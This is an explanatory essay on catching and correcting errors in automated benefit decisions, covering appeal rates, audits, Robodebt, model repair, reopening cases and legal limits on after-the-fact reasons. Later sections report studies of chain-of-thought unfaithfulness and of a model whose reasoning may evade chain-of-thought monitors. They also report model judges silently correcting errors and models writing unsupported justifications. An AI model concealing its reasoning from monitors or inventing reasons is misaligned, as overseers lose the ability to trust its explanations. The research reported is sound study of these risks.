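If 25% of wronged people appeal and reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong decisions they see, appeals correct 17.5% of all wrong decisions (0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175). Reviewers who reversed 90% would raise that share to 22.5%, while doubling the appeal rate among wronged people would raise it to 35%. An agency with limited money might therefore gain more from a clearer notice and a simpler form than from better reviewers.

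The success rate can also stay the same while the system gets much worse. If the agency makes its form so difficult that everybody becomes a fifth as likely to appeal, both kinds of appeal fall by the same proportion, so about 39% still succeed. But the reviewers now correct only 28 errors, or 3.5%.

KFF, a health research organisation, reported on Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the US federal insurance programme for older people. In 2023, insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The appeal rate was lower and the success rate higher than in the invented example. Overall, insurers at least partly reversed only about 9.6% of all refusals.

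When federal health inspectors checked a random sample of refusals from June 2019, they estimated that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. So the 81.7% doesn't show that most refusals were wrong. Comparing the 13% with the 9.6% doesn't show that appeals fix most errors either. The figures come from different years, and an insurer may reverse a refusal that was right at the time because a doctor has since sent a missing document. The figures also don't distinguish decisions made by software from those made by staff.

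### Who appeals, and whether everybody should get a review

The people who appeal an automated decision are not representative of everyone affected by such decisions. The Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* uses the example of exam grades that the International Baccalaureate estimated partly from past data in 2020. Families with more money and know-how are better placed to challenge a grade. If the estimates favoured wealthy schools, appeals could widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils, because richer pupils would get their low grades corrected and keep their undeserved high ones.

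Suppose that, in the invented example, half of the 800 wronged people are well off and half are poor, and that 40% of the well-off people appeal but only 10% of the poor people do. The overall appeal rate is still 25%, and the agency's published figures don't change, but reviewers correct 112 errors for well-off people and 28 for poor people.

Reviewing every decision would remove this inequality, but it could create more errors. If the same reviewers checked all 10,000 decisions, they would correct 560 of the 800 errors but turn 460 right decisions into wrong ones. That would leave 700 errors, compared with 669 when only appealed decisions are reviewed, and it would take 26 times as many reviews. Appeals are efficient because people often know when a decision about them is wrong. In the example, 52% of appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 8% of all decisions.

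Whether reviewing every case helps depends on how accurate the program is. These reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct when the program's error rate is about 6.7%, and more than they correct when the rate is lower.

This helps reconcile two claims in the Psyche essay. The essay says that adding human review to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, a finding it traces to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. It also describes MiDAS, a computer system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Of 40,195 claims that the algorithm labelled as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, about 85% were not. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. The people may have handled different claims, so the comparison isn't exact, but almost any reviewer could improve on a program when 85% of its fraud findings are wrong.

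The essay argues that people should have a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced by audits or an ombudsman, more than a right to a human appeal in their own case. Audits would reach the 600 people in the example who never complained. But they are a poor substitute for an appeal when the error affects only one person, such as a misread payslip, because an auditor is unlikely to pick that person's file.

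An agency can find errors that nobody appeals by checking a random sample of the 9,616 unappealed decisions. A sample of 500 would contain about 31 wrong ones. The check would need to be more thorough than the one used for appeals, because the reviewers in the example would find only about 22 of the 31 and wrongly object to about 23 of the other 469. SNAP already has such a check. Each month, state auditors take a random sample of households, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. The auditors also record the cause of each error, so a state can tell whether it comes from one applicant's form, one official's typing or a mistake in the software.

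## Repairing the rule or model and re-deciding the affected cases

When auditors trace an error to the software, the agency has to correct the cases in their sample, repair the cause, and decide what to do about everyone else who has already received a decision from the faulty system. A repair may fix the case that prompted it but cause errors in others. Even a repair that works perfectly for new cases may leave thousands of old debts in place.

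### Where to make the repair

| What somebody edits | How the edit works | Which cases it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Corrects a record, or the source that supplies it | One person for a mistyped wage, thousands for a faulty source |
| Rule | Changes a line of code or of staff guidance | Every later case that meets the rule's conditions |
| Prompt | Changes the instructions a language model receives with each case | Every later case, though the model may not follow the new instruction |
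| Stored exception | Saves a note that the system looks up when a case fits a description | Later cases that fit the description |
| Model weights | Changes the numbers the model learned in training | Potentially every later case |

A data repair alone would not have helped with the income checker, which used a correct tax record and cannot accept fortnightly figures.

A rule's scope is the easiest to predict, because a programmer can read the conditions under which it applies. By contrast, if an agency adds a sentence to a language model's prompt telling it to count a wage only in the fortnight when the employer paid it, the model processes that sentence in every case. The sentence can change answers that have nothing to do with wages, and the model may still occasionally average someone's income.

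The effect of a stored exception depends on its wording. "This claimant had no wages from March to August" helps one person, while "Seasonal workers have no wages out of season" would apply to many people and be false for some. Exceptions are quick to add, but they leave the faulty rule in place, and the error can return if an exception goes out of date, as often happened in the repair experiment by Wang and colleagues.

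Retraining a model on corrected cases usually changes many of its weights. Nobody can tell from the new weights which answers will differ, so the agency has to test the model to find out.

### Changing one fact inside a model

Model editing aims to change a single fact in the weights and leave everything else alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced an influential method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. They treated one layer of a language model as a store of associations. In this picture, a weight matrix *W* turns a key *k*, the model's internal pattern for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a value *v* that leads the model to write "Paris". ROME replaces the matrix with a slightly different one:

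*W′ = W + abᵀ, chosen so that W′k = v′*

Here *v′* is a value that leads the model to write "Rome", and *abᵀ* is the product of one column and one row of numbers. The method picks the column and row to disturb the layer's other associations as little as possible.

Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering, compared with 96.8% in earlier evaluations, which had fed the model the preceding words of the right answer as it wrote. The methods also failed badly after only 1,000 consecutive edits.

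Even a reliable version of ROME would suit few errors in benefit decisions, because it changes facts about named subjects, while an error such as averaging is in the method of calculation. ROME could in principle change an income limit stored in a model, but an agency can put the limit in the prompt or a database, where anybody can read and correct it.

### Testing the repair on earlier cases

A regression test runs the repaired system on earlier cases and looks for results that were right before and are now wrong. For this, the agency needs the right result in each case from a more reliable source than the old system, such as a tribunal's ruling or a thorough audit.

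Suppose the agency considers two repairs to the income checker. One stops comparing payments with tax records, and the other uses actual pay dates. The agency tests both on three people who each earned 26,000 in the year and received the full benefit of 700 for every fortnight they claimed.

| Test case | Right debt | Old program | Stop using tax records | Use pay dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed 13 fortnights, earned nothing in them | 0 | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |
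| Claimed 13 fortnights, earned 1,000 in each | 2,600 | 2,600 | 0 | 2,600 |
| Claimed 26 fortnights, earned 2,000 in 13 of them | 9,100 | 5,200 | 0 | 9,100 |

Both repairs fix the case that prompted them. Only the other two cases show that abandoning tax records would also erase real debts. A test that only compared new results with old ones would flag the better repair, because that repair changes two of the three results.

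The size of the test matters too. If a repair spoils a share *b* of the decisions that used to be right, a random sample of *n* such decisions will include at least one spoiled decision with this probability:

*P(at least one spoiled) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ*

If a repair makes 1% of correct decisions wrong, a random sample of 100 previously correct decisions has a 63% chance of including at least one of these new errors, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Random samples can still miss harm to a small group, so the agency should add cases with unusual pay patterns or family circumstances. It should also hide some test cases from whoever designs the repair, who may otherwise produce one that works only on the cases they have seen.

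A repair can pass these tests and still change how the law affects people. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies give notice of any "material" change to an AI system and explain its expected impact. A change is material if it noticeably alters the approval rate, the factors that drive decisions, the treatment of particular groups or the system's basic design. For example, a disability model might approve the same share of claims after retraining but rely on medical evidence instead of work history. Claimants would then need to send different documents, and a test that counted only outcomes would not detect the change.

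Minor updates would need only a change log entry recording what changed and why. An agency that later discovers a fault can use the log to work out when the fault began.

### Letting a model repair itself after one failure

Instead of relying on a programmer, an organisation can show a language model one of its failures and let it rewrite its own instructions or code. If the new version scores higher, it is tempting to conclude that the model learned from the failure. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tests this with three measures:

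- *Directedness = result on the failure shown (1 if repaired, 0 if not) − share of the other failures repaired*
- *Category-level spread = share of other failures repaired in the same category − share repaired in other categories*
- *Net score change = (failures repaired − right answers broken) / number of tasks*

Suppose an agent fails 21 of 100 tasks. An edit repairs the targeted failure and 5 of the other 20, but breaks 8 tasks the agent previously got right. The edit's directedness is high, at 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, but the agent's score falls by two percentage points, since (6 − 8)/100 = −0.02.

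As with reviewing every case, the balance between decisions corrected and decisions broken matters. Most decisions in a working system are already right, so breaking even a small share of them can cancel out the corrections.

#### What the public logs contain

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system in which coding agents rewrite agent code over many rounds. It usually picks one of an agent's failures at random, so the agent's other failures are a fair comparison group. A reasoning model reads the log of the failure and proposes a general improvement. A coding agent then carries out the proposal without seeing the failure.

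The analysis by He covers 145 edits from the system's public logs. Only 12 of them (8.3%) repaired the failure that had prompted them, and 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure had made no difference. The edits repaired 11.6% of the agents' other failures. The difference could be due to chance, but if edits had been 8 percentage points more likely to repair the failure that prompted them than other failures, the data would probably have shown it.

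On a set of 58 software tasks used to compare agents, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6. Yet the best agent eventually solved 50% of its tasks. In a simulation that kept the system's rules for choosing which agents to build on, but made edits as likely to hurt as to help, the best agent typically reached 51%. The system may therefore have improved by making many edits and building on the ones that happened to work. A run that always built on the latest working agent, regardless of its score, started at 20% and never rose above 23.3%.

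An edit can have low directedness and still be useful. An edit that removes a cause shared by every failure repairs them all equally, so its directedness is zero. But the small average gains in the logs suggest that this did not happen often.

#### What happened when the model saw the failure and the answer

In a controlled experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of written instructions. It then rewrote the instructions after receiving one of its wrong answers and the correct one. The original instructions were sound in one version of the experiment and, in the other, contained planted faulty rules, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten.

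| | Sound instructions | Planted faulty rules |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repaired each other failure | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Broke right answers | 31% of 143 | 11% of 96 |
| Average score change | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

Seeing the failure clearly helped the model repair it. But when the instructions were already sound, rewriting them did far more harm than good. In more than half of the broken answers, the model ran out of space, used the wrong format or never gave a final answer. One line in the original instructions told the model to reason briefly and specified how to present its answer, and most rewrites changed this line. Rewrites that kept it lowered the score by 4.9 points on average, compared with 26.0 for those that changed it. More lenient scoring roughly halved the overall loss.

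The model also misdiagnosed some failures. One planted rule required the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the right answer was "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the model attributed the error to not following the rule, although it had followed it. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. The paper treats its classification of these diagnoses as exploratory and gives conflicting accounts of whether an AI assistant or its author did the classifying. A benefit agency could make the same mistake if it responded to complaints about averaging with training on how to average properly.

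#### Narrow edits and complete rewrites

A larger experiment added another small model, Phi-4-mini, and an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. In the reasoning tasks, the text that the models could edit no longer included the format of the final answer. Most of the results went against the three hypotheses set out in advance.

| Hypothesis | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Database agent |
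|---|---|---|---|
| The model repairs a failure more often if it sees that failure than if it sees a similar one | Yes, by 20.0 points | 6.7 points more often, but not significant | No difference |
| Editing one section breaks fewer right answers than rewriting everything | 0.6 points fewer, small enough to be noise | No, 2.4 points more | No, 4.5 points more |
| The benefit of relevant feedback depends on how much the model may edit | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

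The database agent did as well with a similar failure as with the original because the two often had the same cause, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders. Similarly, if many complaints to an agency come from one fault, any of them may be enough to guide the repair.

Its narrow edits broke about 5% of right answers, compared with 0.3% for complete rewrites, but they also gained more (11.2 points against 4.4). Over half of the usable complete rewrites reproduced the old agent. The narrow edits had an unfair advantage because the researcher used knowledge of the bug to choose which code the model could edit. The location of the edit also mattered for Qwen3-4B. When it could edit only the arithmetic section, it repaired 65% of the new test questions that the rounding rule had spoiled, even after seeing an unrelated failure. Complete rewrites with the same feedback repaired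 8%.

The study also tried regression screening. The model had up to three attempts at a repair, and the old version was replaced by the first attempt that scored at least as high on a separate set of questions. This screening rejects bad repairs, but the model still has to produce a good one. For Phi-4-mini, screening cut the share of right answers broken by complete rewrites from 14.0% to 9.6%, and by narrower edits from 15.0% to 7.9%. Narrow edits by Qwen3-4B gained 3.7 points with or without screening.

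After eight rounds of edits, the choice of method hardly mattered. When the instructions contained the faulty rounding rule, three methods gained between 13.3 and 14.5 points, each by removing the rule. When the instructions were sound, no method gained more than 0.6 points on average. The experiments used small models and mostly planted faults, and the agents in the logs ran on models that were old by 2026, so current frontier models may do better. Still, it makes sense that repairing a system from a single case helps when many errors share a cause that someone can remove.

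### How Robodebt continued after people won their cases

Robodebt had that kind of cause, yet it lasted for more than three years. Terry Carney's legal analysis *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) describes how this happened.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes people had reported to Centrelink, the country's benefits agency. Officials had long done this by hand and calculated about 20,000 debts a year. Robodebt removed the human investigation and raised about 20,000 a week. It treated a person's average income as their actual income in each fortnight and left them to prove otherwise. An average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, so the debts had no legal basis. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

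Some people challenged their Robodebt debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the agency's decision with its own. The tribunal ruled against Robodebt in about 210 cases. Each ruling helped the person who had brought the case, but together the rulings covered fewer than 3 in every 10,000 of the debts.

The government never appealed against these rulings. The tribunal's first level heard benefit cases in private and did not publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have led to a public hearing and ruling. If the government had lost, it would have had to apply the ruling to everybody. According to Carney, the Royal Commission into the scheme found that the government did not appeal because it wanted to avoid this outcome. Without an appeal, the agency could accept each correction and continue to send out debts calculated in the same way.

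Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. People first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department often refused or delayed the formal decision they needed before they could appeal.

The Federal Court ended the scheme's legal defence in *Amato v Commonwealth* on 27 November 2019. The case was about one person's debt, but the ruling was public and its reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging. Carney notes that the scheme was stopped only because it was illegal, and doubts that the older safeguards would have stopped a lawful scheme that got its facts or mathematics badly wrong.

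Undoing the debts took much longer. In May 2020 the government announced refunds that people would not have to apply for. It had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion in all. It cancelled the debts in bulk, so officials did not have to collect old payslips to work out what each person had really owed. A class action also won compensation, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, more than six years after *Amato*.

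Even compensation can cause new errors if a program counts it as income and reduces someone's benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that a planned law would exempt the payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income testing.

The investigation was harder because the department had not labelled Robodebt cases. Staff who wanted to count the tribunal cases had to read the files and look for suspiciously steady fortnightly income. They could not do this for the far more numerous internal reviews, and nobody knows how many people lost at that stage and gave up.

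### A later dispute over which fortnight income belongs to

Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024, and the new one has stronger powers. It can publish important benefit rulings without naming the claimant, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers, departments or an oversight body called the Administrative Review Council.

A problem with income apportionment, the practice of assigning earnings to particular fortnights, soon tested these powers. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of similar debts fairly promptly. In December 2024 the new tribunal's president referred the problem to the Council, which declined in March 2025 to hold an inquiry. The referral power allowed the tribunal to identify the problem quickly but not to make anyone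 resolve it.

The High Court settled a legal question about income apportionment in 2026, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*. Angelica Dino (2026) describes the facts in *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*. Chaplin received youth allowance in 2014–15 while working at a grocery store, and mistakenly reported his income after tax instead of before it. His weekly payslips gave total hours and pay but not the days he had worked, so nobody could tell exactly how much he had earned in each benefit fortnight.

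The law counts income in the fortnight in which a person first earns, derives or receives it. The court rejected Chaplin's argument that the department had to ignore his wages if it couldn't tell when he had earned them. It held that if a decision-maker can establish when somebody received income but not when they earned it, the income counts in the fortnight they received it. The tribunal had made a legal error, but it would have reached the same result without it, so the court dismissed Chaplin's appeal.

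This ruling does not support Robodebt's method, because an annual total, unlike weekly payslips, does not show even roughly when the money arrived. The ruling does show the value of suspending recovery before rewriting the software. If Chaplin had won, many debts like his might have disappeared. But an agency that had re-decided all its cases on his reading of the law in 2024 would have had to decide them again in 2026.

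A suspension can also end while people still disagree about whether the fault is gone. Australia's employment department paused some automated cancellations of unemployment payments under its Targeted Compliance Framework, a points system for people who miss job-search requirements. The software did not match the legislation, and according to Carney the illegality began in April 2022. Some of the paused measures were due to restart on 26 October 2026, and The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that they did, although welfare groups had warned that legal concerns were unresolved and that people could be left without money for food or rent.

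### Which old cases to reopen

When an agency learns that a fault has affected many decisions, it can reopen all the affected cases, reopen only those where somebody asks, or leave the decisions in force while it repairs the system.

| Choice | Who benefits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen every affected case | Everybody the error harmed, including people who never complained | High cost, long delays and new mistakes |
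| Reopen on request | People who hear about the error and apply | Many of the people harmed never ask |
| Leave decisions in force during the repair | People who rely on decisions that were right | People keep paying false debts or going without benefits |

Caputo is cautious about setting aside every decision that an AI system has made. In a system that handles huge numbers of claims, this could void decisions about millions of people, many of whom the flaw did not affect. The agency might not have enough staff to decide all the cases again, and claimants would have to wait. He therefore suggests that remand without vacatur, which leaves decisions in force while the agency corrects them, may often be the better remedy. But if the system has systematically refused benefits to people who qualify, a court may have to set the decisions aside.

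A court could also issue an injunction against one practice, such as issuing debts based on averages, and let the rest of the system continue. If the problem lies in the agency itself or in its dependence on a supplier, the court could order outside audits or changes to how the agency buys software.

Caputo's worry about claimants in limbo applies mainly to decisions that give people something. If a court set aside millions of benefit awards, people could lose their income while they waited. Setting aside millions of debts takes nothing from the people who supposedly owe them, although the government has to wait for any money it is due. This difference helps explain why Australia could cancel Robodebt's debts in bulk. It also suggests that an agency should stop collecting doubtful debts as soon as it discovers the fault, even if the repair takes months.

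Reopening cases only on request costs much less, mostly because few people ask. Suppose the British government had waited for requests instead of reviewing all 200,000 Carer's Allowance cases, and that a quarter of the roughly 25,000 affected carers and 2% of the others had applied. At the same cost per case, reviewing those 9,750 cases would have cost about £3.7 million, compared with £75 million for all of them, but would have left about 18,750 wrong debts in place. The application rates are invented, but Robodebt suggests that a quarter is optimistic when people must first go through several internal reviews.

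A request procedure works better when the agency can't identify the affected cases from its own records, such as which carers had irregular earnings or which claimants still have payslips. It could write to everybody who might be affected, briefly explain the error, and say exactly what to send. When its records are good enough, it can run the repaired program on all the old cases and have staff examine those whose results change. The income checker couldn't do this from annual tax totals, because the repaired version needs pay dates.

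A full review can also show that someone owes more than the agency thought, as in the third test case above, where the debt rises from 5,200 to 9,100. People may be afraid to ask for a correction if it could cost them money. The agency could promise to use the review only to reduce debts, if the law allows it, but it would then knowingly leave some errors in people's favour uncorrected.

The age of the cases also matters. Chaplin's wages dated from 2014–15, the department obtained his tax data in 2019, and the High Court ruled in 2026. Few people keep payslips that long. Dino reports that in response to the ruling, Legal Aid NSW, a public legal service, repeated its support for a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, which the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended.

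## What the reasons and the record show after a correction

A correction can give the claimant in the averaged-income case the right result but the wrong explanation. Her debt may be gone, but if her file still contains "income: 1,000 per fortnight", the next program or official to read it may calculate another debt. If the explanation is poor, other people whose debts have the same cause may also not learn of the fault.

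### How a correction can spoil the reasons

A corrected notice can still give the old reason for the decision. Notices often combine calculated figures with template text, so an agency that corrects only the figures might tell a claimant, "You owe 0 because your income was above the limit." She would notice that this makes no sense, but the same reason would look normal if the correction had only reduced her debt.

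Someone may also write a justification to fit the result. Suppose a reviewer tells a language model that the claimant owes nothing and asks it to write the decision letter. The model might write that she "reported her income correctly", although nobody has checked this. The file would then contain a finding that no decision-maker made.

In a silent correction, the new decision avoids the error without naming it. The letter might correctly tell the claimant that she had no income in the 13 fortnights and owes nothing. But a reader couldn't tell from it that the agency had divided her annual income by 26, or that other claimants might have false debts too. Rules about explanations may allow this. Daly notes in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that the Canadian government's directive on automated decisions requires a "meaningful explanation" only for negative decisions, and cancelling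 a debt is a favorable one.

### How often model judges name an error

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured silent correction by having eight models act as judges in simulations of 120 real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted one false procedural fact in one side's argument, usually about what the lower court had decided, and left the official record correct. Another model then classified how each of the 3,832 rulings treated the error.

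| Treatment of the planted error | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it as fact | 111 | 2.9% |
| Named it and rejected it | 634 | 16.5% |
| Gave the true fact without mentioning the error | 2,988 | 78.0% |
| Did not address the fact | 99 | 2.6% |

The models rarely adopted the error, but most of their rulings gave no sign that one side had got a fact wrong. With a plain prompt, they named and rejected the error in 9% of rulings. This rose to 25% when the prompt also listed a judge's duties, such as evaluating arguments by legal merit and the evidence in the record, although none of the listed duties was to name errors. Claude Opus 5 rose from 53% to 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1% to 28%, while two of the other models hardly changed.

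The classifications are uncertain. When three people labelled a sample of 100 rulings, a majority confirmed only 5 of the 15 supposed adoptions, so the true adoption rate may be even lower. One of the three counted 76 of the 100 rulings as naming the error, and by that person's labels the list of duties made no clear difference. The models may also have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record.

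A judge doesn't have to list every mistake a lawyer makes, so not mentioning an error in these rulings isn't always a fault. The omission does more harm when an earlier decision about the same person relied on the error. An agency doesn't have to depend on the model to report changes, because an ordinary program can compare the old and new findings and list every one that changed.

Qualifications can also disappear from the reasons. In another test by Xie and colleagues, models wrote parliamentary reports from witness evidence in which each key claim had two stated limitations, such as a small sample. The reports left out both limitations for 47% of the claims they cited, compared with 33% when the models received a list of duties. Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as a loss, so the comparison between the two conditions is more reliable than the percentages themselves.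 The same could happen in the income case if a model shortened "an average of 1,000 per fortnight, pay dates unknown" to "income: 1,000".

### Reasons after the event in American law

American federal courts limit an agency's ability to fill gaps in its reasons after a decision, under a rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had restricted shares that a company's managers bought during the company's reorganisation. The Commission relied on principles of fairness that courts had developed, but the Court held that those principles did not support the order. Other findings might have justified the order, but the Commission had not made them, so the Court sent the case back.

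The Supreme Court required that the grounds on which an agency acted be able to support its order, but it did not require the Commission to give its reasons in any particular form. The rule also allows an agency to reach the same result again on new grounds. The Commission did so after reconsidering, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1947.

Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts regularly uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may approve a lower court's judgment for different reasons. Stack argues that the stricter rule for agencies comes from more than distrust of their lawyers.

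The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) explains what an agency may do after a court finds its reasons inadequate. The case concerned DACA, a programme for people who had come to the United States as children. It protected about 700,000 of them from deportation and let them apply for permission to work. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme because the Attorney General had concluded it was unlawful. A court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one.

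The department could either elaborate on its original reason, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for any reasons, provided it followed the procedure for new decisions. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, chose to leave the 2017 decision in place and explain it further. But she added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it. Neither point appeared in Duke's memorandum, so the Court refused to consider them.

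Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule stops lawyers from inventing reasons in court but doesn't stop the agency's own officials from adding reasons later. He considered requiring a new decision a useless formality. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". People need to know the reasons when the government acts so that they can respond, and if an agency keeps changing its reasons, everybody has to keep responding to new ones. Kavanaugh's objection is strongest when a new decision would certainly be the same. Even then, the new decision has a date and an author, and the people affected can challenge it.

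### Later evidence of reasons in England

English courts have more discretion. The main authority is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), about a man who had moved from Greece and applied for emergency housing. The council asked people in Greece to confirm his account, received no reply and refused to house him. An officer later swore that the real reason was that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal did not let the council change its reasons in this way.

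According to a passage quoted in *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013), later evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". Estates Gazette's examples of acceptable corrections include fixing a transcription error, restoring words left out by accident, and clarifying unclear language.

In *Lanner Parish Council, R (on the application of) v The Cornwall Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal applied this approach to a housing development. The council had permitted 25 homes and recorded that this complied with its policy, which allowed only about 12. During the case, the council produced evidence that its planning committee had known about the mismatch all along. The Court of Appeal held that a public authority may not contradict its own official records in this way, except in exceptional circumstances.

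UK Human Rights Blog describes the rule as part of a trade-off. Courts reviewing official decisions seldom hear witnesses, so a claimant can rarely question an official's account. In return, the authority has to stand by its records. The parish council that challenged the permission still lost, partly because Cornwall Council had by then made a new decision to approve the homes, for accurate reasons.

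CASCAIDr's *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W [1998] ELR 291 (QBD)* (2017) explains that a court does not automatically accept late reasons, even if it believes they are the original ones, although the court accepted them in that case. Landmark Chambers' *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* reports that a judge warned a planning inspector against using a witness statement as a "backdoor second decision letter". But Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear* reports a licensing case in which the judge thought it "plainly appropriate" for a council to rely on fuller reasons.

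### Asking a model to explain an old decision

Judges developed these rules for officials, who may remember why they decided as they did, but a language model has no memory of an earlier session. If an agency asks it in June to explain a decision it made in March, the model receives the file, the outcome and the question, and generates a plausible answer. Nothing in this process checks the answer against whatever produced the decision, and the model could explain another system's decision just as fluently.

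*Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) raises the same problem with software that reconstructs reasons from an automated system's output. The software may give reasons that its developers trained it to treat as legitimate, which may differ from the ones that influenced the decision.

In the income case, suppose that the original notice mentioned only income above the limit and a 10% penalty, and that a model later wrote one of these explanations. No court has applied the rules to exactly these facts, so the last two columns are predictions.

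| Later explanation | What the record contains | American federal agency | English public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We divided 26,000 by 26" | The division | Probably allowed as elaboration | Probably allowed as clarification |
| "We imposed the penalty because she misreported her income" | No finding about misreporting | A new reason, so the agency needs a new decision | Probably a fundamental alteration |
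| "We took her payslips into account" | Only the tax record | No support in the record | A contradiction of the record, so allowed only in exceptional circumstances |

The explanation a court is most likely to allow would help the claimant more than the agency, because it reveals the averaging. A court that accepted that explanation would probably find the debt unlawful.

The timing of an explanation matters even more for a model than for an official. Nielsen's memorandum took her department about two months, but a model can write ten explanations in a minute, and an agency could submit the one that best suits its defence. The agency should therefore treat a regenerated explanation as a guess about the original reasons and check it against the log. If the log contains no reason, the agency should admit this and make a new decision. These rules matter less when a tribunal can find the facts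 itself, because it can check the payslips and cancel the debt whatever the agency's reasons were.

### Whether a model's reasoning shows what drove its answer

An agency could avoid the timing problem by saving the model's chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer. This text dates from the time of the decision, but it may still leave out factors that influenced the result.

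In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, but the 2026 experiment on withdrawn preferences had a similar result: agents kept avoiding a provider because of a preference that none of them mentioned.

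The newest models may be harder to check in this way. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Monitorability is how well someone reading the model's working text can detect what the model is doing. Astra's was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

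OpenAI concludes that models in Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

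These results count against treating a chain of thought as proof, though they don't establish that Astra would give false reasons in an ordinary benefit case, where nobody has told it to hide anything. According to Gizmodo, a group that included OpenAI researchers described monitoring chains of thought as valuable but "fragile" in 2025. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

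An agency can test some stated reasons by changing an input, the same way it would look for unrecorded dependencies. If the stated reason for finding no income is the payslips, but the model still finds no income when the payslips are changed to show wages, that reason is probably wrong or incomplete.

A safer arrangement would limit the model to reading the payslips and entering the wage for each fortnight with a page reference. An ordinary program would then calculate the entitlement. The reasons given for the amount would be accurate, because the program would follow exactly the rule and figures in the record. Anyone could check the model's entries against the payslips, so it would matter less how the model arrived at them.

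### What the corrected record should contain

A good record of the correction keeps the first decision and adds the second. For the averaged-income case, it could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Original decision | Demand for 2,860, kept in full and marked as superseded |
| Superseded finding | Income of 1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights, calculated as 26,000 ÷ 26 |
| Cause | The program treated an annual average as actual fortnightly income (the same code for every case with this fault) |
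| Who found the error | The claimant, who sent her payslips; a named reviewer confirmed it |
| What the agency reopened | Income, entitlement and debt, penalty, notice |
| What it preserved, and why | Right person; lives alone, so the full rate is 700. Neither finding used the income figure |
| Versions | Original: version number of the income checker. Correction: the same rate and 50-cent rule, which an official applied by hand because the checker can't accept fortnightly figures |
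| New reasons | No wages in any of the 13 fortnights, so 700 was due in each. The total of 9,100 is what she received, so there is no debt and no penalty |
| Who signed | A named official, for the whole decision |
| Further action | Demand withdrawn, any payments refunded, other bodies informed, fault reported to the programmers |
| Appeal | How she can challenge the new decision, and by when |

The shared code for the cause would let the agency find every corrected case with the same fault, which Australian staff could not do with Robodebt. Writing out each preserved finding avoids disputes like the one in *Begum*, where the order named only topics. Both people and software have to be able to read the "superseded" mark, or another program may use the old figure of 1,000.

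If the case later goes to a fresh decision-maker, the agency should hold back the superseded part to avoid anchoring.

The claimant needs something much shorter than the record:

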